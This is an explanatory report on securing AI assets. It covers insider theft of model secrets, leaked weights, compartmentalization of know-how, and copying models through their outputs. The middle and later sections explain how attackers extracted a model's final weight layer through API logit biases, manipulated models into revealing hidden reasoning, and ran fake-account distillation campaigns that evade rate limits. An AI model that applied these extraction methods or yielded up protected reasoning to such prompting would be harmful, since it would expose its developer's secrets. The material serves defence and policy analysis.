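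The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how Google noticed. The dates suggest that Google took a long time, since Ding could still download the files about eight months after the last of these uploads. A limit on the volume of outgoing data would hardly have helped, because 2,000 pages over eleven months averages about six a day. As plain text, the whole collection might come to 6 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the refrigeration firm's add-on.

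Blocking uploads to any account Google did not control would have been more useful, because the files could not then have reached Ding's account. The rule would have had to distinguish between accounts on the same service, since a filter that allowed all traffic to Google Cloud would have let his uploads through. Least privilege might have helped too. Ding worked on GPU software, but the secrets also covered Google's TPU chips and network cards. If he did not need the documents about that hardware for his job, he should not have been able to open them.

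The other well-documented case rests on one side's account. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to components across all its technology. On 25 July 2025 he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. xAI says he tried to hide this by renaming and compressing the files before uploading them and by deleting his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later with a job at OpenAI already arranged, and on his last day he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

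xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. That was 17 days after the event and ten days after Li had left. xAI also says that he admitted taking the files, both in writing and in meetings with his lawyer present. It later alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*.

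If this account is right, xAI had the evidence but nobody looked at it in time. It needed an automatic block, or at least an alarm that somebody had to answer the same day. Li's share sales were another warning. xAI had just arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares, the second part because it valued his work and wanted to keep him, and he received the last payment on the day of the alleged copying. Fenwick advises closer monitoring of important employees who are selling equity, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. However, many people sell shares and stay, and a company that treats each of them as a suspect may give them a reason to leave. Waiting for a resignation letter before cutting access is fairer to staff, but on xAI's account Li didn't resign until three days after the copying.

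Beck Reed Riden also describes xAI's claim that another former employee copied code with AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files directly between nearby devices. A gateway that counts the data leaving the company's network cannot detect such a transfer. The company has to block it on the laptop itself, or keep the code on a server where engineers edit it through a remote window, like the one Dana uses to test the model.

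### Customers, suppliers and their employees

Companies often give access to people outside their own staff. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and then depended on every researcher to keep a promise not to share them. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

Mistral had fewer recipients, but one of its models also leaked. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared online. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, who blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked copy was a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. In some tests it still outperformed Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, according to The Decoder's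 *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mistral had watermarked the weights with a hidden pattern that can identify a copy. A watermark may deter someone who knows about it and can help the owner trace a leak, but it cannot undo the leak. Mistral could have prevented this one by letting the customer use the model only through an API. If a customer insists on having the weights, the owner should count the customer's employees in n. Twenty early customers with ten users each add 200 people whom the owner has not interviewed and cannot monitor.

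Outsiders can still reach a model behind an API by using someone else's access. Press reports from April 2026 describe what appears to be the supplier breach that Anthropic later included in its risk report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, writes that a handful of people in a private Discord chat reached the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The users reportedly got in with the contractor's credentials, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had gone beyond the supplier's environment (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

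David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but Lindner thought thousands of people at them probably had access. If each of 3,000 users has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak. The actual route in was through a supplier, which that count would not have included.

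The group could use Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, which Meta and Mistral could not do. Under zero trust, a guessable address should not have mattered, because a contractor's login opens only the models that the contractor is working on, even if the contractor can find the others.

### Why know-how does not fit in a vault

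The refrigeration engineers' rule about leaving out repeated repairs takes up fewer than 100 bytes when written down, so no cap on outgoing data could stop it from getting out. The add-on is about a million times larger.

The rule is hard to protect partly because of its size, but also because an engineer has to understand it to apply it, and then she has her own copy. A vault lets a program read a model's weights on people's behalf, so Dana can get diagnoses without seeing the weights. The firm cannot separate use from copying in this way for an idea. It can cancel the engineer's login when she leaves, but she will still know the rule at her new job.

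The number of people who know a secret also grows over time. If 50 people at a laboratory know a technique, and each year ten of them leave and new staff take their places, 100 people will know it after five years, and half of them will no longer work there.

Know-how includes knowing what failed. If the engineers spent four months trying to add photographs to the fault descriptions and only made the diagnoses worse, a competitor who heard about it could save four months. Companies rarely list failed experiments among their secrets, and an engineer who mentions one over dinner may not realise she has disclosed anything valuable. It would also be very hard to prove that a competitor had used the information.

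A RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to work out how a company can protect this kind of know-how. It divides algorithmic insights into three groups: those that concern training, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data; those that improve a model after its main training, often cheaply; and those that make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable when it runs. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge.

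Such insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that obtains a few months' worth of a competitor's methods can therefore save much of the cost of a training run.

Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks:

- **Complexity and size.** A tuning trick fits into a sentence. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise.
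- **Access.** A small research team can keep some techniques to itself, but many are useless until engineers and technical support staff apply them.
- **Medium and location.** An insight may be in code, a slideshow, a chat message or someone's head, and often in several of these at once.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product's answers or speed. A subtle training trick may leave no trace.

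How much a thief would want a secret also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays valuable. The refrigeration firm's rule is poorly protected by its size but well protected by limited access and low observability, since three people know it and no customer could guess it from the diagnoses.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture behind today's language models. It transformed the field, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The most valuable ideas may therefore lack the protection that a large weights file gets from its size.

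### What the experts feared most

The RAND team consulted ten experts at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten more separately. It also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each kind of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and whether defences would work. The team combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that the attack is likely to succeed.

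The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six additions are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Most of these six would be a poor way to steal terabytes of weights, but a thief may need only a camera pointed at a whiteboard to steal an idea.

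Elicitation is an intelligence technique in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards what they want to know. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. If a stranger at a conference dinner asks a clever question about data cleaning, a researcher can't easily tell whether it is elicitation or ordinary professional interest.

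The workshop participants consistently ranked attacks through people as the greatest danger. Even the weakest attackers could cause some kinds of leak, including those through former employees, exposed passwords, fake messages and badly configured systems. These leaks happen because of the defender's mistakes, which an amateur can exploit as easily as a spy.

AI tools add a way for secrets to spread inside the company. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest one team's method to another team that has no permission to read it. The assistant then has broader access rights than any of its users. It should have access only to what the person it is helping may see.

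The panel is listed as having eight experts in security engineering or leadership and three in attacks through people, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Its ranking of threats is therefore more reliable than any view it had of how much the defences would burden a research team.

### Five levels of protection for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Like RAND's levels for weights, they are cumulative and run from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. A company also needs suitable protection for its weights, since someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. But the two levels can differ, and a company might want the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

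The two schemes overlap heavily at the lowest levels and then diverge. RAND's SL2 keeps weights off laptops, which eliminates many kinds of attack. Researchers carry their ideas wherever they work, so the company can only reduce how many people know each idea and how many places store it. The central principle of the scheme for protecting ideas is therefore compartmentalization, which means splitting information so that each person knows only what their work requires.

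The report gives the example of an imaginary laboratory where one team has found a training recipe that uses much less computing power than competitors' recipes. Dr Chen, who chooses training data for another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices and networks | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
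| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing; security training; exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names; screening of new staff; no personal devices or removable drives | A member of the other team writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs and flags the transfer |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; travel rules; no cloud-based AI coding assistants | Two people approve the summary, and a hidden mark identifies her copy |
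| ISL5 | Staff who belong to one compartment only; no remote work; possibly housing on site | An administrative office passes on her request, because she does not know who works on the recipe |

ISL2 depends on managers and habit, with no technical barrier between teams, but it is still a large improvement on ISL1. At ISL1, an attacker who steals any employee's password can read the recipe, while at ISL2, Dr Chen's password gives access only to her own team's files and a summary. At ISL3, monitoring can also detect an employee who requests material from one compartment after another, even if each request looks reasonable by itself.

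ISL4 includes some old methods from intelligence work. Staff in powerful positions must take holidays so that a substitute can notice anything irregular. They must also report relationships that might expose them to pressure. The company may set "canary traps" by giving each team a slightly different version of a secret document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Canary traps in training recipes need care, because a team that receives a false setting may waste a training run on it.

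### What splitting a secret achieves

Suppose 40 researchers know all four parts of a training recipe, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that the whole recipe leaks that year is 3.9 per cent. If the laboratory instead splits the researchers into four groups of ten, each knowing a different part, the chance that at least one part leaks is still 3.9 per cent. The chance that all four leak in the same year falls to about one in 100 million, provided the leaks are independent.

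In practice, somebody has to put the parts together. If two research directors know the entire recipe, the chance that one of them leaks it is 0.2 per cent, roughly 200,000 times the risk from the four groups combined. Compartmentalization has cut the total risk by a factor of about 20, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the two directors, so they deserve more attention than the other 38 people together.

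The sum also depends on a single part being worth little without the others. That may be true of a long training pipeline, but a rule like the refrigeration firm's has no parts to separate. Summaries can also give away valuable information. When Dr Chen learns how the recipe's efficiency changes with the data, she knows something a competitor would pay for, even though she has never seen the recipe.

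Compartmentalization can protect a large body of know-how better than it protects any single idea. A departing researcher will still take what she knows, but if the laboratory has divided up access well, it loses one method instead of its whole way of building models.

### What it costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the costs but don't quantify them. They expect little disruption at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable constraints at ISL3, which they compare to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. Security is likely to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights, because a rule about one file affects the people who handle it, while a rule about ideas affects every meeting, message and business trip.

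The most direct drawback is slower research. At ISL1, Dr Chen gets a complete answer within minutes, but at ISL3 she waits for someone on another team to write a summary, and if it raises a new question she has to start again. Researchers often don't know which detail will matter, so the summary may leave out the one she needs. At ISL5, each person can belong to only one compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly difficult because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

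Teams that cannot see each other's work will also repeat it, especially failed experiments, which people rarely write up for other teams even when they are free to. If three groups each spend two weeks and $200,000 of computing time on the same idea that does not work, the laboratory has spent $600,000 on a result it could have had for $200,000. It could reduce the waste by appointing a few reviewers to see every group's plans, but those reviewers would know more than almost anyone else at the laboratory.

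Recruiting probably becomes harder, although the evidence is only indirect. ISL4 calls for reviews of publications and social media, limits on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places. At ISL5, a company may have to restrict its most sensitive insights to people with one country's security clearance. Researchers who want to publish, attend conferences and work from home can choose other employers. Those who dislike the rules may leave, taking with them know-how that the rules were meant to keep in the company.

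The experts agreed that the strongest measures are expensive and are needed against the most capable attackers, but they disagreed about whether the protection is worth the price for a particular company. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, but most of those from intelligence considered them essential against state attackers.

Companies say little about how they restrict knowledge internally. Anthropic's published controls mostly concern the weights. xAI listed its protections in its complaint against Li, where it had every reason to make them sound thorough. They include background checks, security training followed by a test, a dedicated security team, a written policy, an outside security standard as a baseline, and updated, encrypted employee devices. Several of these correspond to measures at ISL2 and ISL3. Disk encryption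 protects the data on a lost laptop, but it doesn't stop an employee who knows the password from copying that data.

xAI's list, which it calls incomplete, does not mention dividing knowledge between teams. The company says it gave Li "restricted and controlled access" for his job, but that job covered its whole technology. This is normal for one of the first 20 engineers at a startup, and it means that the people who know everything are there from the beginning. A company that introduces compartments later can limit what its new employees learn, but it cannot shrink what the founding team already knows.

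The refrigeration firm faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It should write down the rule about repeated repairs, store it with the repair records, and tell all three engineers plainly that it is confidential. If only one engineer knew the rule and prepared the training data, nobody else would know how to train the next version if she fell ill or resigned. For a firm with three engineers, that is a greater danger than theft. When one of them leaves, the firm should cancel her access the same day, check the logs for the preceding weeks and go through with her what she may not pass on.

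The firm should also expect the rule to get out eventually. An engineer who takes it to a competitor can use it only if that competitor has years of repair records showing which jobs a second technician had to redo. The firm can restrict access to its own records, even though it cannot control what its engineers know, and it could start by checking whether 200 people need to be able to download them.

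## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A competitor who can't get the refrigeration firm's records, model weights or engineers can still become a customer. Premise 4, that using the model reveals too little to rebuild it, therefore depends on how much a paying contractor can learn from the model's answers.

Access control alone does not prevent this kind of copying, because the policy engine evaluates each request separately. A contractor who stays within his daily cap could send 50,000 questions over several years and have every one approved. At 300 tokens an answer, he would collect about 60 megabytes of text. The firm has no control over a diagnosis once it reaches his phone.

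Someone copying a model through its answers uses extraction to recover part of the original model, or distillation to produce another model that behaves like it.

| | Extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | A hidden part of the original, such as some weights, the system prompt or private reasoning | A separate model with similar abilities |
| How it works | Calculation, or tricking the model into repeating hidden text | Ordinary training on saved answers |
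| How close the copy is | Sometimes almost exact | Approximate, and best on the kinds of question the copier asked |
| What the owner can do | Often close the gap by changing the API | Make it slower and more expensive |

Whether either is unlawful depends on contracts and trade secret law. Extraction has the shorter history, at least for large commercial models.

### Working out a layer of weights

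Before 2024, researchers could rebuild only small, simple networks from their answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact information about the weights of commercial language models for the first time. A toy example can show the linear algebra behind their method.

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. To choose, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The last step of the calculation is a multiplication:

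z = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, a list of d numbers that sums up the text so far and changes with every prompt. W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token. The result, z, is the list of scores. The hidden dimension, d, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, d was 4,096 and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens.

Since d numbers determine all the scores, the scores cannot vary freely. For example, a model with five tokens and d = 2 might produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) for another. Every further prompt must then produce a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second, such as (3, 2, 5, 8, 1), which is three times the first plus twice the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, he never finds a list that isn't a combination of these two, so he concludes that d is 2.

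With a real model, the attacker sends more than d random prompts and combines the lists of scores into a matrix. The rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent lists in it, equals d. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which additional lists added only noise. They first tried this on open-weight models whose dimensions they could check. On a model with 2,048 dimensions, they counted 2,047. On the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, they counted 757 and then found that the model effectively used only that many.

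The attacker can also recover W from the same matrix, up to a linear change of coordinates. Rewriting every hidden vector in different coordinates and adjusting W to compensate would leave all the scores unchanged, so the attacker recovers W × G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (scores adjusted so that the probabilities add up to one) of only the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens, to make the model use certain words more or less often. Together, these two features were enough. The attacker adds a large bias, B, to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to the model's usual favourite, R. For each of the four tokens, i, he can then calculate

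z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

where y stands for the log-probabilities that the API returned. He repeats this with the next four tokens until he has the whole list.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment. Recovering W from two older models, ada and babbage, cost $4 and $12. For two versions of the more capable GPT-3.5, the team recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering all of W would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were right and asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

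An attacker who pays these prices gets very little of the model. For the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, W, the last layer, would contain 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2 per cent of the total. For the version with 65 billion it would be 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer, which nobody can run by itself, although d gives competitors a clue to the model's size. They also saw no obvious way to reach the layer before the last, because the calculations further back are not simple multiplications.

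OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Preventing customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias stops every version the team tried, but some customers need it, for example to restrict a model to a list of permitted words. Adding random noise to the scores also works, but makes them less useful. A separate team led by Matthew Finlayson found the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that others could have found it too.

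The refrigeration firm can avoid the problem by returning only text, since its contractors don't need scores. It should still expect users to extract the system prompt eventually, and should keep passwords and trade secrets out of the prompt.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation needs no flaw in the API. The copier writes prompts, saves the answers of the stronger model (the teacher) and trains a weaker one (the student) to produce them. If x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and θ stands for the student's weights, the training software adjusts θ to make this sum as small as possible:

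loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ)

The term p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, y_t, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum runs over every token of every saved answer. If the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 90 per cent, that token adds 0.1 to the loss. At 1 per cent it adds 4.6, so the software changes the weights more. This is the same next-word training used in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of text from the web.

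A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever scored well, so the developer needs a way to score the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria for this purpose. Other prompts collected tasks for the student to practise on. An owner who looks only for customers saving long answers would miss both uses.

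### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a technician reports that a freezer's compressor never stops, and the refrigeration model answers "worn door seal". A student trained on that answer learns to connect one symptom with one fault. The trace might show that the refrigerant pressures are normal, so the compressor is probably healthy and heat must be getting in from outside, and that frost near the hinge points to the seal. A student trained on these steps gets many more tokens to learn from, and some of the steps apply to other faults.

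OpenAI tested this on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on the exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries. The difference remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

Providers therefore often withhold the trace, and copiers try to get it by other means. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match what the model actually did, but it can still be good training material. Another laboratory, Moonshot AI, later tried to reconstruct Claude's real traces. Copiers who try to recover real traces are using extraction to get better material for distillation.

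Several weaknesses in how providers hide reasoning traces became public in 2026. In August, researchers found that weaker models could recover hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent to their customers, according to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026). The flaw also endangered customers, because some of those blocks were in public logs and contained their passwords and API keys.

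OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* then reported in September that the company had stopped an organised attempt, active since early July, to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. By zero-trust standards, nothing had gone wrong, because authorised accounts had sent requests through the proper channel.

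In October the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue it. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed raw reasoning traces that OpenAI normally withholds. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) adds that the flaw let the researchers move traces between models, which could make distilling a rival's model cheaper.

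OpenAI has since made its models much harder to trick. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei writes. If those rates held outside the tests, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts for each trace, up from about two. Collecting 100,000 traces would take 50 million attempts, and so many failures would be hard to overlook. But the tests cover methods that OpenAI knows about, and the compaction flaw was new when Xint found it.

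### The campaigns that companies and governments describe

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
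| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

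*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger case, which Anthropic reported to US senators in June. Anthropic said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, or about 14 requests a day if they were spread evenly over twelve weeks, fewer than the 20 that a refrigeration technician sends.

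Other American companies made similar complaints. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (quoted by TechInformed). Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

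The most detailed government accusation is in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

According to the agencies, the six companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, through cloud providers, and through aggregators, which sell access to many models and remove information about who is asking. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around regional restrictions. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to see whether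 a provider had started tampering with them.

The agencies advise model developers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. They also advise developers to share what they find with competitors, cloud providers and aggregators, since each sees only part of a campaign.

### How far the evidence goes

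Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, because it competes with the laboratories and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it says distillation undermines those limits.

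The advisory is further evidence, but it is not entirely independent. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory refers to industry disclosures, and the advisory's account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours matches Anthropic's. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their view that the Chinese government probably knew.

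One list in the advisory covers models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until August and September 2025. They could have contributed to later DeepSeek models, but not to the R1 released in January 2025.

The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of data from distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, treats this as the sharpest point in the advisory. But DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run and not the earlier research, so it was a poor measure of the cost of building such a model even without distillation.

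The public replies to the advisory came mainly from the Chinese government. The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also complained of a "double standard" and threatened to retaliate if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment about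 the June accusation when Chen and Zhang published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

Anthropic agrees with the ministry that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method, and laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about copying someone else's model against its owner's terms, through accounts with false identities. The ministry's general defence of the technique does not address the fake accounts. The charge of a double standard is stronger, since American developers also trained on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

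It is harder to tell how much Chinese progress owes to distillation. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that distillation made more difference before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because training on example answers then accounted for more of a model's improvement. He adds that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a laboratory can distil without using Claude or GPT. If he is right, cutting off every fake account would slow Chinese laboratories less than the agencies suggest.

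Anthropic's figures don't settle how much copied answers improve a model. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February report. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, its total would be 300 million, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pre-training. But a model learns far more per token from a good reasoning trace than from an average web page, and Anthropic may not have found every account. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

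There is therefore strong evidence that large-scale copying takes place, but much weaker evidence that it is the core of these companies' success. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, observes that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". The first finding is enough to support premise 4. Well-funded competitors consider the answers worth creating tens of thousands of fake accounts to obtain, so a public service cannot assume that its answers reveal too little to be worth copying.

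### What the owner can do, and what it costs

**Identity checks** make fake accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks on universities, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as one of these. The checks also delay honest researchers and small companies, which tend to have the fewest documents to show. They do not help much when a distiller gets access through a reseller with real customers, because the reseller's account is genuine.

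**Rate limits** work well against a single account but poorly against a large network of accounts. If a provider allows 100 requests a day per account, a distiller with one account would need more than 400 years to make 16 million exchanges, but one with 20,000 accounts would need eight days. Lowering the limit to ten a day would extend this to 80 days, but it would also make the service useless to most businesses.

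**Detection across accounts** looks for patterns that a single request doesn't reveal. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of one such prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment details and synchronised timing exposed other accounts. To find such patterns, the provider has to analyse its customers' prompts, which some customers will dislike. It also needs information from competitors to see the whole campaign. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this exchange or what legal protection the participants would have.

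Mistakes are also likely, because few customers are distillers. Suppose 2,000 of a provider's million business accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 1,800 distillers' accounts and 9,980 others. About 85 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

This matters most for the agencies' advice to **alter the answers** that suspected distillers receive. A provider might give them shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of argument, or a varied style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, since a distiller who knew would switch to another account, but they say safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about any change. In the example, nearly 10,000 honest customers would get worse answers at full price without knowing why. SecureWorld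 notes that any heavy user may now wonder whether this has happened to them. A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only after several independent signs of distillation, or by asking the customer for proof of identity first.

**Hiding or summarising the reasoning** protects the most valuable material and leaves the answer intact. OpenAI does this and also uses software to scan what a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. The software drops protected reasoning from a conversation if someone edits an earlier message. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes these safeguards as one layer, alongside model training, detection and action against whole campaigns.

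Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to oversee the model. O'Shei objects that customers are billed for the hidden tokens and need them to follow what an AI agent is doing. A trace is not always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. The objection is much stronger for agents that can delete files or spend money than for a chatbot that answers questions. The refrigeration firm might show the full reasoning to its own technicians, who need to judge whether a diagnosis makes sense, and give contractors a two-sentence explanation.

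**Watermarks** in the answers can help prove copying afterwards. The serving software might secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves and bias the model so that 55 per cent of its words come from the favoured half. In 10,000 words, chance alone would produce about 5,000 favoured words, give or take 50, so 5,500 would be unmistakable. A student model trained on many such answers may show a weaker form of the same bias. If the bias were a tenth as strong, 50.5 per cent of the student's words would come from the favoured half, and the owner would need about a million words of its output to be equally sure.

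A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers first. Watermarking may also make the teacher's writing slightly worse. A faint trace of the watermark in another model doesn't prove theft, because customers publish answers on the web, where any developer's software may collect them by accident. A watermark is useful as evidence alongside account records, but it doesn't prevent copying.

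None of these defences can prevent distillation while the model's answers remain useful. They can delay it and make it more expensive, which may be enough if the owner's lead would be short anyway. Lawfare doubted that the American government's plans would deter Chinese laboratories.

### What distillation leaves behind

The student model has its own weights and is good mainly at what its developer asked the teacher about. If a contractor collects only diagnoses of supermarket freezers from a refrigeration firm's model, his student learns little about cold stores, even if the firm's model can diagnose both. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misdiagnoses a worn door seal as a compressor fault, the student will too, and the contractor has no repair records that would reveal the error.

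Kratsios conceded in his April memo that the copies do not match the full abilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the copies are similar and cheaper, which is good enough for many customers, so the owner of the original model can lose sales to a clearly worse copy.

Anthropic warns that distilled models will probably lack the safeguards that stop a model from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Someone distilling a model has no reason to collect its refusals, and can train the new model to answer anything.

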